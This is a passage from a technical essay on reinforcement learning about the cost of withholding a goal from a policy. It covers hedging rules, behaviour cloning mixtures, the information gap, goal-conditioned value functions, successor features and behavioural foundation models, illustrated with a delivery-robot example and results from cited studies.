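| Always opens the left jar | 1 | Infinite |

Memory recovers most of the performance lost to the missing information. The square-root rule recovers much less, but it avoids the failure in the last row, where the agent never finds the cookie in a fifth of cases. The robot in the previous section that knocks at a random door each time follows the same rule, with equal odds.

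If there is only one attempt, however, the best policy is always to open the left jar. Ghosh and colleagues derive a formula that connects the two cases. In their version, each wrong attempt incurs a penalty of 1, and a discount factor γ shrinks later penalties. At γ = 0, only the first attempt counts, so the policy should always choose the most likely option. At γ = 1, the square-root rule applies. For the two jars, the formula implies that the policy should start to randomise once γ exceeds 0.5, and that at γ = 0.9 it should open the left jar about 70% of the time.

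Training may not produce this hedging if the uncertainty appears only after training. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent to name the item of clothing in a picture, guessing again after every mistake. It could learn the right label for all 10,000 training pictures, so it faced no uncertainty about them, and giving one fixed answer per picture was optimal. On new pictures it sometimes guessed wrong, and then repeated that guess until the 20-step limit. Two variants, one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that eliminated failed guesses, did better on new pictures, although all three agents performed equally well in training.

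An entropy bonus adds randomness, but not necessarily the right amount. Eysenbach and Levine show that if the reward for option a is ½ log p(a) and the bonus has strength 1, the optimal policy is the square-root rule. This result requires a reward that already depends on p(a). Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a bonus that ignores p(a) can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

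A designer might also want to protect the worst-served goal, however unlikely it is. Eysenbach and Levine define robust-reward control as maximising the return under the least favourable reward function in a given set. If the set contains the rewards for both addresses, the delivery robot should use the lobby at c = 0.6. At c = 0.4 it should toss a coin between the flats, which gives each address an expected reward of 0.5. They prove that training with an entropy bonus also maximises the worst-case return, but over the set of rewards r(s,a) − log q(a|s) for every possible policy q. A designer's goals may not be in that set, so adding the bonus doesn't guarantee a fair compromise between them.

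### When the policy imitates instead

Imitation leads to different compromises, because the training measures how closely the policy matches the recorded actions and never how well those actions turn out. Suppose the records come from experts who each knew their goal. In state s, a fraction p(g|s) of the records belongs to experts with goal g, who choose action a with probability π_g(a|s). Action a therefore appears in that state with frequency

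Σ_g p(g|s) · π_g(a|s)

A flexible enough policy trained by behaviour cloning matches these frequencies, so it reproduces the mixture of experts. The delivery robot cloned from couriers never uses the lobby and averages p² + (1 − p)². With equal odds this is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for a reward-trained robot. At p = 0.8 the clone gets 0.68 and the reward-trained robot 0.8. In the jar example, a clone of people who knew where the cookie was would match the odds and need two attempts on average, slightly more than with the square-root rule.

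In longer tasks the mixture is easy to overlook. All the records from halfway to the west flat come from couriers with west parcels, so a clone that took the west turn by chance will complete the delivery there. A single trip would look purposeful, and an observer would have to compare many trips with their addresses to find that the clone's destination doesn't depend on the address.

When actions are numbers, such as a steering angle, designers often train the clone to minimise the squared difference from the recorded action. The best prediction is then the mean. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean is to drive straight at it. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the smallest achievable error into variation within each way of acting and variation between them. Suppose couriers are bound for either end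 of the corridor with equal odds, and their stopping points vary around the correct door with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance within each group is 0.0025 and the variance between the groups is 0.25. About 99% of the smallest achievable error is then due to the missing address, and further training would not remove it.

The reward-trained robot in the corridor also stops at the midpoint when its penalty is the squared distance to the correct door, because stopping there earns a decent reward under either address. The clone would stop there even if every parcel left in the corridor were stolen, because its training doesn't use the reward.

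*Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, notes that a finite network may settle on one of the recorded ways of acting instead of the mean. The clone then serves one goal and neglects the rest, much like a reward-trained policy that commits to one goal, but the goal it serves need not be the most likely one.

Generative policies avoid the mean by turning random noise into an action, so the same observation can lead to either turn. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, find that the smoothness of the map from noise to action limits this approach. If the map is smooth, nearby noise values must give nearby actions, so covering both left and right requires either a very sharp transition or a band of noise values that produce the useless actions in between. Their experiments on simulated navigation and on a physical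 robot with two valid ways of doing its task support this account. A perfect generative policy would avoid the obstacle every time, but without the goal it would still choose a side at random.

### Training on one goal after another

The averaged reward applies when training mixes the goals throughout. If a designer trains the policy on one goal and then on another, each stage follows its own goal's gradient, and the first stage can slow learning in the second. Suppose the delivery robot trains only on west parcels until it chooses the west flat with probability 0.99 and each other option with probability 0.005. When it switches to east parcels, the softmax slope for the east flat starts at about 0.005, compared with 0.156 for a robot that starts by choosing evenly. If the second stage is short, the robot will keep much of the behaviour it learned for the first goal.

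*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this kind of persistence in agents that navigate mazes from images. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps and rewarded the agent for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape. The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. After training, the researchers put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, using 276 pairs of objects.

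The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When each object was given a single score, fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs, the scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage often persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about new features. For instance, an agent that had already learned to pursue a red object of another shape learned much less about crosses from a red cross than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

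Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value depends on the sum of its features' values. Each training stage adjusts the values of the current goal's features until the goal's value reaches a fixed target. In a simplified version, the target is 1, all feature values start at zero, and the agent learns every feature equally fast. Training on a red diamond then raises red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross now has a value of 0.5, so training on it next adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and cross. Red rises to 0.75 and cross to 0.25, while diamond stays at 0.5. Reversing the stages would leave cross at 0.5 and diamond at 0.25. In the model, the order makes no difference if the goals share no feature, and the experiments found no strong effect of order in that case.

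Even so, the order of the training stages explained little of the overall variation. Across a larger set of 298 agents, some of which also saw irrelevant objects in training, the full model had an average prediction error of 0.151. A version that treated the stages as simultaneous did almost as well, at 0.153. A version that used only the last stage had an error of 0.204, so it helps to know the earlier goals too. Guessing that all outcomes were equally likely gave an error of 0.368.

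The results come from one type of maze, one algorithm and one network design, with a single training run for each agent. The agents could also see the current goal object in the image, so unlike the delivery robot, they did not have to learn a different action for the same state in the second stage. The tests measured which of two objects an agent preferred, so they don't show how much of its reward on the first goal it would have lost.

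## Measuring what leaving out the goal costs

When each parcel is equally likely to go to either of two addresses, a delivery robot that isn't told which one earns a reward of 0.6 per parcel. Whether that is a good score depends on how much the robot could earn if it knew the address. The difference between the two rewards is the reward lost by leaving out the goal, and a designer can estimate it before deciding whether to add the goal as an input.

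### The information gap

Write V*_g for the highest expected return that any policy can earn when the goal is g. A policy that receives the goal can behave differently for each one, so at best it earns V*_g on every goal and averages Σ_g p(g) · V*_g. Call this the informed return. The **information gap** is the informed return minus the best average that a goal-agnostic policy can earn:

Δ = E_g[ max_π V_g(π) ] − max_π E_g[ V_g(π) ]

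The two terms differ only in the order of averaging and maximising, so the policy can change with the goal in the first term but must be the same for every goal in the second.

The gap is never negative. Take any goal-agnostic policy π. By definition V_g(π) ≤ V*_g for every goal, so the average of the left side over goals cannot exceed the average of the right side. That holds for the best goal-agnostic policy too. Moving everything under one sum gives

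Δ = min_π Σ_g p(g) · [ V*_g − V_g(π) ]

Each bracket is the policy's shortfall on one goal, and none can be negative. The sum is therefore zero only if the policy has no shortfall on any goal with p(g) > 0, so the gap is zero exactly when a single policy is optimal for all of those goals. This holds even when the goals have different transitions, so it also covers the problems in which averaging the rewards gave the wrong answer.

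*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) calls the average shortfall of a particular policy its "optimality gap". The information gap is the smallest optimality gap that any goal-agnostic policy can have. To explain where a positive gap comes from, the paper shows that for any two versions of a task, either some policy is optimal for both or there is at least one "conflict state" where the optimal actions differ. For the delivery robot, the entrance is a conflict state. But a conflict state creates no gap if the policy never has to enter it. Two goals might require different actions in the cellar, for example, but the gap would still be zero if the best route for both goals avoided the cellar.

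### What the goal is worth

Decision analysts call this quantity the expected value of perfect information. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* applies it to ecology, credits it to Raiffa and Schlaifer, and gives the same formula with an unknown state of the world in place of the goal. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* as the expected benefit of eliminating all uncertainty before making a decision. To judge whether research is worth its cost, they multiply the benefit per person by the number of people the decision affects.

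The same calculation works for the robot. At even odds the gap is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 per parcel, so a scanner that reads addresses is worth up to 400 units of reward over 1,000 parcels. If it costs more than that, the robot should keep using the lobby.

Imperfect information about the goal is worth less than seeing the goal, and it is worth nothing if it doesn't change what the policy does. In the earlier example, a sticker that matched the address 80% of the time raised the robot's average reward from 0.6 to 0.8, so it was worth 0.2 per parcel. Reading the address would add another 0.2. A sticker that matched only 55% of the time would add nothing, because following it would earn 0.55 and the robot would keep going to the lobby for 0.6.

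Memory can also close part of the gap. When the robot had two parcels for the same address, it would have earned 2 if told the address. It earned 1.2 without memory, a gap of 0.8, and 1.5 when it remembered its first reward, a gap of 0.5.

### How large the gap can be

If rewards are never negative and there are M goals, the best goal-agnostic policy keeps at least 1/M of the informed return, regardless of the goal probabilities. As with the earlier bound from Kwon and colleagues, a policy that pursues a single goal is enough to reach this bound, here the goal with the largest p(g) · V*_g. The informed return is the sum of M such terms, so the largest is at least 1/M of it.

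The earlier bound compared the best memoryless policy with the best policy that has memory. This bound is stronger because it uses the informed return, which is at least as high as the return of any policy with memory. It is exact in a building with ten equally likely flats and no lobby, where every goal-agnostic policy earns 0.1 and the informed return is 1.

The bound fails when rewards can be negative. In an example from the last section, each of two actions earned 1 under one goal and −2 under the other, and staying put earned 0. The informed return is 1, and the best goal-agnostic policy earns 0% of it. If we add 2 to every reward, the informed return becomes 3 and the same policy earns 2, or two thirds of it, although the gap is still 1. A percentage of the informed return is only worth quoting when zero has a clear meaning, as it does for success rates.

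### Why the average is not enough

The gap is itself an average over goals, so it can be small while one goal does very badly. For the delivery robot with a lobby reward of 0.6:

| Share of west parcels | Best goal-agnostic return | Information gap | Shortfall on west parcels | Shortfall on east parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

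When the odds change from even to 90% west, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size, but the east flat loses its service entirely. So anyone who reports the gap should also report the shortfall on each goal.

### Estimating the gap with trained policies

In a problem of realistic size nobody can calculate V*_g exactly, so the estimate has to come from policies that someone has trained:

- a specialist for each goal, which trains on that goal alone and whose return stands in for V*_g
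- one goal-agnostic policy, which trains on the full mix of goals
- one goal-conditioned policy, which trains on the same mix and receives the goal as an input

The designer then runs the specialists, the goal-agnostic policy and the goal-conditioned policy on the same test episodes and records the return on each goal separately. The average difference between the specialists and the goal-agnostic policy estimates the information gap. The difference between the goal-conditioned and goal-agnostic policies is the gain from supplying the goal with this training method. If the goal-conditioned policy still falls short of the specialists, its single network receives the goal but has not learned to perform as well as they do on every goal.

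Imperfect training distorts the estimate:

measured gap = Δ + training shortfall of the goal-agnostic policy − training shortfall of the specialists

Training a goal-agnostic policy badly exaggerates the loss from leaving out the goal. In Su and Petrik's pest-control problem, a policy that was told which model applied scored −168, while natural gradient descent, without that information, scored −542. Su and Petrik's other algorithm scored −361 without it, so at least 181 of the 374 points between the first two scores come from poor optimisation.

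Poor specialists cause the opposite error. They make the measured gap too small, and can even make it negative. Benjamins and colleagues warn about this, and also that when there are too many goals to train a specialist for each, the estimate depends on which goals the designer picks.

### General and specialised agents in CARL

Benjamins and colleagues carried out the first half of this comparison with CARL, their library of standard reinforcement learning tasks with adjustable features such as gravity, friction and pole length. Almost all of these features change how the environment responds, and only 4% directly affect the reward. The experiments therefore measure how much hiding a fact about the environment hurts performance more than they measure the effect of hiding a goal.

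The experiment used two simple tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. In Pendulum, it swings a pendulum upright and holds it there. For each task, the researchers drew 64 lengths for the pole or pendulum. They trained one general agent on all 64 in rotation, without it being told the length, and a separate specialist on each length. They then tested every agent on the lengths it had trained on, for ten episodes each.

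On CartPole, the general agent scored at least 30 points below the specialists in both mean and median. Benjamins and colleagues don't consider 30 points a large loss, but the general agent also finished around 40% fewer episodes, so the average score alone would hide most of the drop in performance. The score difference on Pendulum was smaller.

It is harder to tell how much of the loss was due to the hidden length. In Beukman and colleagues' pole-balancing task, the policy without the length eventually did about as well as the others but needed several times as much training. Some of the CartPole difference could also be due to slower learning.

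Separating the two causes requires an agent that receives the length. In another experiment, Benjamins and colleagues trained one on Pendulum by appending the length to its observation. Average performance in training barely changed, although some runs failed altogether, which made the error margins wide. Either the missing length was not the main obstacle, or the agent did not learn to use it. On a simulated walker whose surroundings varied in viscosity, the same method made learning faster and more stable and raised the final score. When specialists outperform a general agent, adding the input is therefore worth trying, but it may not help.

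### The value of information in allocating care

Demiray, Güneş and Örmeci (2020), in *Modeling and Optimizing Resource Allocation Decisions through Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, calculated the gap for a planning problem. A health service has limited places in a special care programme for people with several chronic diseases. In each period it decides which groups of patients get the places, based on their health. Nobody knows exactly how patients' health will develop or how much they will benefit, so the study uses 200 scenarios. One plan has to serve all of them, just as one policy has to serve every goal when the goal is hidden.

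They varied the number of periods and a parameter ε, which sets how far the scenarios can differ from a central estimate. The first column of results below is the expected value of perfect information, as a percentage of the return from the best single plan. The second is the benefit of planning for all 200 scenarios together instead of assuming one of them is true. Both are averages over plans of 5, 10, 20 and 30 periods.

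| Spread of scenarios, ε | Value of knowing the scenario | Value of planning for all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 0.25 | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| 0.50 | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Perfect information was worth between 1.72% and 17.66% across all the settings, and 7.88% on average. Its value depended far more on how much the scenarios differed than on the length of the plan. When the scenarios are similar, finding a good compromise is worth about twice as much as finding out which scenario is true, but when they differ widely, knowing the true scenario is worth a lot more than even the best compromise can capture. These scenarios vary randomly around a centre, but goals need not. With two delivery addresses, for example, every goal is at one end of the range or the other, so the spread is as large as it can be.

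### Robots that never receive their instructions

Robots that follow written instructions provide a more direct test, because the instruction is the goal. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" and outputs the robot's movements. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained with the instructions masked, so that it had to act on the images alone, with the same type of model trained with its instructions. Both learned by imitating demonstrations, not from reward, and there were no specialists, so the experiments measure what the instruction adds for a policy trained by imitation.

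The first experiment used 24 simulated RoboCasa tabletop tasks, most of which involve moving an object from one place or container to another. The model without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the model with them in 47.8%. With 50 trials per task, or 1,200 per model, chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

The results for single tasks vary much more. Without instructions, success fell from 60% to 26% at moving an object from a plate to a bowl, and from 56% to 20% at moving one from a cutting board to a tiered basket. Yet the model without instructions did better on ten of the 24 tasks, including putting a bottle in a cabinet, where it scored 70% compared with 46%. At 50 trials each, differences below about 20 points are weak evidence. The two large losses are hard to attribute to chance, and they are not visible in the overall average.

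The second experiment used LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. Lian and colleagues trained on all four suites together and ran 500 trials per suite.

| LIBERO suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

On the first three suites, the model did nearly as well without ever receiving an instruction. The drops of 6 to 8 points on Spatial and Long are too large to be chance variation given the number of trials, but they are small compared with the collapse on Goal.

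The suites differ in whether the scene reveals the task. In Spatial, Object and Long, each scene goes with a single task, so a model can infer the goal from the image. In Goal, all ten tasks start from the same arrangement of objects, so the image doesn't show whether the robot should, for example, put a bowl in the drawer or on the stove.

Lian and colleagues express this as an inequality. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

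I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that instruction and action share once the image is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If the scene identifies the task, the right side is zero and the instruction adds no information about the action. If one scene has ten equally likely tasks, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A test set in which every scene has its own task therefore cannot show the effect of leaving out the instruction, however many tasks it contains.

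The 9.8% success rate on Goal almost exactly matches the 9.7% expected from a model that picks one of the ten tasks at random and then carries it out as reliably as the instructed model. This fits the earlier result that a cloned policy reproduces the mixture of its demonstrators. However, a model that always performed the same task would also score about 10%, and only a breakdown by task could distinguish the two.

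A policy trained on reward might do better than 10%. If the time limit allowed, it could complete one task after another until it reached the right one, as the searching policies did in the last section. The demonstrations show one task at a time, so cloning them doesn't teach a policy to do this. The 88-point difference measures the effect of removing the instructions from this imitation learner, and the information gap for the same tasks could be smaller.

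Other researchers have blanked the instructions of models trained with them, which is a different test because an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models this way on LIBERO Goal, and they succeeded in 0% to 9.2% of episodes. Three never succeeded, which is worse than guessing a task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) swapped the instructions instead. One policy, trained on both ambiguous and unambiguous scenes, carried out the instructed task in 98% of trials where only the instruction identified the task, but in 0% where the layout identified it. It had learned to ignore the instruction when the scene made it redundant.

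*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports a result that fits less well. Blanking the instructions given to a model named OpenVLA-OFT changed its performance little on Object, as expected, but the only significant drop was on Long. Ide and colleagues did not test that model on Goal, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

For the third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of robot demonstrations, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different. The model without instructions fitted the training data fairly well, with an error of 0.13 in predicting the recorded actions, against 0.08 for the model with instructions. They call these errors comparable, though the first is more than 60% higher. In the simulator, the model without instructions succeeded in almost 0% of trials. The model with instructions averaged 55.2% on the same benchmark,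 so the different scenes alone cannot explain the failure.

Their explanation is that the model had learned to infer the task from incidental features of the training scenes, such as the lighting or the background, and that these cues no longer worked in the simulator. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, but it does show that leaving out the goal can make little difference on the training data and a larger one elsewhere. Lian and colleagues propose a training objective that favours actions from which the instruction can be recovered, but they consider collecting more ambiguous scenes the more fundamental solution.

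### Deciding whether to supply the goal

A designer can sometimes tell without training anything that the policy doesn't need the goal as an input. The gap is zero if one way of behaving is best for every goal, or if the policy's observations will always identify the goal. But the designer has to check that the observations do this in the situations where the policy will run, since a second task in a familiar scene is enough to make the goal ambiguous.

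The default should be to supply the goal. Leaving it out is reasonable only if obtaining it would cost more than the information gap and the goal-agnostic policy also does acceptably on each goal separately. When 90% of parcels go west, reading the address gains just 0.1 per parcel on average. A designer who looked only at that average might decide against the scanner, and the east flat would never get a parcel.

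## Giving the goal to the policy and the value function

Adding one input, the address, removes the delivery robot's reason to compromise. But an agent with thousands of possible goals cannot learn each one from scratch, so it has to reuse what it learns about one goal for others. Many training methods also use a learned value function to improve the policy, and the designer has to decide whether that function receives the goal too.

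### Why the goals stop competing

When the policy receives the goal, its score is

J(π) = Σ_g p(g) · V_g(π_g)

where π_g is the way the policy acts when the goal is g. Suppose the policy is unrestricted, so that changing its behaviour for one goal leaves its behaviour for the others as it was. Each term then depends only on its own π_g, and we can maximise the terms one at a time:

max J = Σ_g p(g) · V*_g

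This is the informed return from the last section, so the information gap has closed. Each goal's probability p(g) only multiplies that goal's term, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best for that goal. The same policy is optimal for every goal distribution that gives each goal a positive probability. A goal with probability zero adds nothing to the score, so training doesn't reward the policy for handling it well.

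Without the address, the delivery robot switched from the lobby to the west flat when the share of west parcels passed 0.6. With the address, it takes each parcel to the right flat, whether east parcels make up half the total or one in a hundred, and it has no need to choose a door at random. The argument doesn't average the transitions across goals, so it also holds when the goal changes how the environment responds.

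The goal distribution still affects how quickly the policy learns. Suppose the robot has a separate softmax parameter for each combination of address and destination, and starts by choosing every destination with equal probability. If parcels are split evenly between the two addresses, the slope for the west flat is +0.078 under the west address and −0.089 under the east one, and these no longer cancel because they belong to different parameters. If only 1% of parcels go east, however, all the slopes under the east address are a fiftieth as large, and the robot takes far longer to learn where those parcels go. A neural network shares parameters between goals, so if it is too small, the goals can still compete to some extent.

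### Kaelbling's tables and the Horde

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that set their own goals, trace the idea of one agent with many goals to the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced an algorithm called DG learning, where DG stands for "distance to goal". It stores a number DG(s,a,g) for each state, action and goal state: the expected number of steps to reach g from s if the agent takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. The number is 0 when s = g, and otherwise

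DG(s,a,g) = 1 + Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) · min_a' DG(s',a',g)

In state s, the agent picks the action a with the smallest DG(s,a,g) for its current goal g. After each real step from s to s', it moves DG(s,a,g) part of the way towards 1 + min_a' DG(s',a',g).

A step from s to s' does not depend on the agent's goal, so the agent can use it to update its value estimates for every goal at once. Kaelbling called this all-goals updating, and reports in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* that with changing goals it needed about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning did. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates Q(s,a) for a single reward function. Much later, Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018) extended the idea from tables to deep networks in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*.

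The tables grow quickly, and with 10,000 places and four moves, DG needs 400 million entries. To reduce this, Kaelbling divided the map into regions, each with a landmark. The agent heads for the next landmark until it is in the goal's region, so it only needs distances to nearby places and landmarks. In a small grid, this version learned faster at first and ran more than three times as fast, but its final performance was lower because its routes had to follow the landmarks.

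DG learning covers only goals that are places to reach. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) allows almost any goal that a reward can express. Its system has many independent learners, called demons. Each demon has its own policy, reward, final reward and rule for when an attempt ends, and learns the value function these define. All the demons learn at the same time from the same stream of experience. This requires **off-policy learning**, which is learning about one policy from actions that another policy chose.

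In one test of Horde, a wheeled robot chose at random between spinning left, spinning right and stopping for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each. From this experience, eight learners, called demons, each learned to maximise a different sensor reading, and all eight ended up with near-optimal policies. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so training the eight one after another would have taken about twice as long as training them together. But Horde has a separate value function for each goal, so it has none for a new goal.

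### Universal value function approximators

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaces a separate value function for each goal with a single function, V(s,g) or Q(s,a,g), that takes the goal as an input. Each goal has its own reward R_g and discount γ_g. The discount also acts as a stopping rule because it is zero in any state that completes the goal, so later rewards don't count. If the goal is to reach a place, entering it earns a reward of 1, and a state's value is multiplied by γ for each extra step between it and the goal.

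The simplest architecture joins the state and the goal into one long input and passes it through one network. The alternative has two streams. One network turns the state into a short list of numbers u(s), called an embedding, and another turns the goal into an embedding v(g) of the same length. A simple function then combines them, usually the dot product:

V(s,g) = u(s) · v(g)

When goals are themselves states, the two networks can share their early layers, so what they learn about a state when the agent is in it also helps when that state is the goal.

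The two-stream design corresponds to compressing a table of known values, with one row for each state and one column for each goal, into row and column embeddings whose dot products reproduce the entries. In the delivery robot's reward table, the rows are destinations and the columns are the two addresses. The dot products match this table exactly if the west flat has the embedding (1, 0), the east flat (0, 1) and the lobby (0.6, 0.6), and the two addresses have (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each embedding could hold only one number, the best least-squares fit would give the west flat, east flat and lobby values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 under both addresses, so the robot would again choose the lobby.

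Schaul and colleagues train the two streams in two stages. They first factorise the table, which gives a target embedding for each row and column without using any description of the states and goals. They then train one network to produce the row embeddings from the actual states and the other to produce the column embeddings from the actual goals. In Lava World, a grid with deadly squares and doors that teleport the agent to the next room, this was about ten times faster than training the whole system to predict the values directly. Small embeddings were often enough, because an agent can act well as long as the best action has the highest estimated value. In a grid of four rooms, the agent already behaved optimally with short embeddings, although the value estimates kept improving as the embeddings grew.

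These tests started from correct values, which a learning agent doesn't have. One solution was to train a Horde on some of the goals and fill the table with its estimates. The other was **direct bootstrapping**, in which the function's own estimates serve as training targets:

Q(s,a,g) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a,g) + α · [ r_g + γ_g · max_a' Q(s',a',g) ]

Here α is the step size, and the agent applies the update to a randomly chosen step and a randomly chosen goal. Learning could become unstable, so a distance-based output kept values between 0 and 1. In a Lava World with two 10 × 10 rooms, the agent fell short of optimal behaviour but generalised well once training covered about a quarter of the state-goal pairs.

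Unlike Horde, a UVFA can estimate values for goals it never trained on. Schaul and colleagues scored the resulting behaviour on a scale where 0% is random and 100% is optimal.

- In a one-room Lava World, they trained on a random half of the goals, with embeddings just large enough for about 90% quality on the training goals. They describe the quality on the other half as useful.
- In the four-room grid, they used goals in three rooms only. The function had met the fourth room's squares as states but never as goals, and it scored 24% there.
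- In the video game Ms Pacman, the goal was to eat one particular pellet, given by its screen coordinates. They trained a Horde of 150 demons directly on the screen image and built a UVFA from 29 of them. For five other pellets, its value maps looked similar to those of the demons trained on those pellets.

In the first two tests, held-out goals surrounded by training goals were a much easier case than goals in a new region, where the function had to rely on what it had learned about the squares as states. The Ms Pacman comparison was by eye, and the paper reports no score for playing the game with the new values.

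These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Later methods still give the network the goal as an input, but most have dropped the first stage, in which values were learned separately. The standard loop that Colas and colleagues describe trains one goal-conditioned network directly, on stored experience that the agent relabels with other goals. A different form of the factorised table is now used in agents that have to handle any reward function.

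### Successor features

A UVFA has to guess the value of a new goal from its resemblance to old ones. If rewards are weighted sums of known features, r_w(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w, the agent can calculate part of the answer. The **successor features** of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy will collect:

ψ^π(s,a) = E[ φ(s_0,a_0) + γ φ(s_1,a_1) + γ² φ(s_2,a_2) + … ], starting from s_0 = s and a_0 = a

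The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum, which gives Q^π_w(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a)·w. An agent that has learned ψ^π for a policy can evaluate that policy under any new weights with one dot product.

An agent with several stored policies can also combine them by taking, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them. This step is called generalised policy improvement. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) explain in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that, if the successor features are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good for the new weights as every stored policy.

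The combined policy can still miss the best behaviour, as their example of a traveller in a new city shows. The traveller knows the best coffee shop and the best restaurant. Other places serve both coffee and food, but searching for one reduces the reward by 0.07. Suppose the traveller wants coffee and food equally, with weights of 0.71 each. Either known place gives a reward of 0.71, while a place that is good at both gives 1, or 0.93 after the search. The stored policies come from days when the traveller wanted only coffee or only food. Under the coffee policy, the traveller would still go to the coffee shop after searching and would only lose 0.07, so the combined policy never searches. Voting among the specialists failed to find the delivery robot's lobby for a similar reason.

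Borsa and colleagues therefore make the policy an input as well. Their universal successor features approximator, or USFA, learns ψ(s,a,z), where z is the set of weights for which the policy is optimal. The value of that policy under some other weights w is ψ(s,a,z)·w. For a new goal w, the agent chooses one or more candidates for z and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. If the only candidate is w itself, the agent relies on its network to generalise, as a UVFA does. If the candidates are the training goals, it relies on policies it has practised. Their error bound has one term for the distance from w to the nearest candidate and another for errors in the candidates' successor features, so adding w as a candidate reduces the first term but may raise the second.

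The experiments used a simulated 3D room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons, which the agent saw through a first-person camera. In training, each goal rewarded just one type of object. The test goals mixed the types, and some had negative weights, so the agent had to avoid objects for the first time. All the agents generalised fairly well, and the USFAs did considerably better than ordinary UVFAs. Including the four training policies among the candidates clearly improved performance, but adding the new goal to them sometimes reduced it, particularly with negative weights. When training sampled z more widely, the version that used only the new goal did nearly as well as the others.

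### One agent for any reward function

Successor features help only if someone has chosen features that can express the new goal. Later methods learn the features from data. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a **behavioural foundation model** as an agent that trains in one environment without rewards and can then produce approximately optimal policies for a broad family of reward functions, without further learning or planning.

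Many of these agents use a forward-backward representation, which *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out alongside its rivals. It starts from the successor measure M(s,a,s'), the expected discounted number of visits to state s' after taking action a in state s. Rewards play no part in M, but M is enough to value any reward that depends on the state:

Q_r(s,a) = Σ_s' M(s,a,s') · r(s')

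M is a large table, with a row for each state and action and a column for each future state. The method factorises it in much the same way as Schaul and colleagues factorised theirs. If ρ(s') is the share of the data in which state s' appears, it fits

M(s,a,s') ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s') · ρ(s')

where F and B are networks that output vectors. Putting this into the sum above gives

Q_r(s,a) ≈ F(s,a,z)·z, with z = Σ_s' ρ(s') B(s') r(s')

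The reward function now enters only through the vector z. This vector also determines the policy, which takes the action with the largest F(s,a,z)·z. In training, the agent samples many vectors z and uses recorded steps without rewards to learn the visits that each policy would make. To set a task later, someone labels recorded states with rewards. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) gives 10,000 as the typical maximum number of labelled states. The agent averages B over these states, weighted by the rewards, and passes the resulting z to its policy.

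Jeen and colleagues point out that a policy trained to reach states does not reliably cover goals such as making a simulated walker run, since no single state means "running". Both a reward function and z can express that goal. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies the approach to a humanoid robot. It trains one policy in simulation, guided by recordings of human movement, and that policy can then follow a given motion or maximise a given reward without retraining.

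In theory the forward-backward form can represent any reward function, but an exact factorisation may need vectors with as many components as there are states, and practical vectors are much shorter. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) guarantees only that the agent's policy is optimal if the reward is a weighted sum of the features the agent has learned. If two rewards differ only in something those features leave out, the agent computes the same z for both and acts identically.

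Learning the features can go wrong too. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that features trained to predict the next state's features can collapse, which leads to poor performance on new rewards. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a different error, in which an agent trained on recorded data misjudges actions that the data don't contain.

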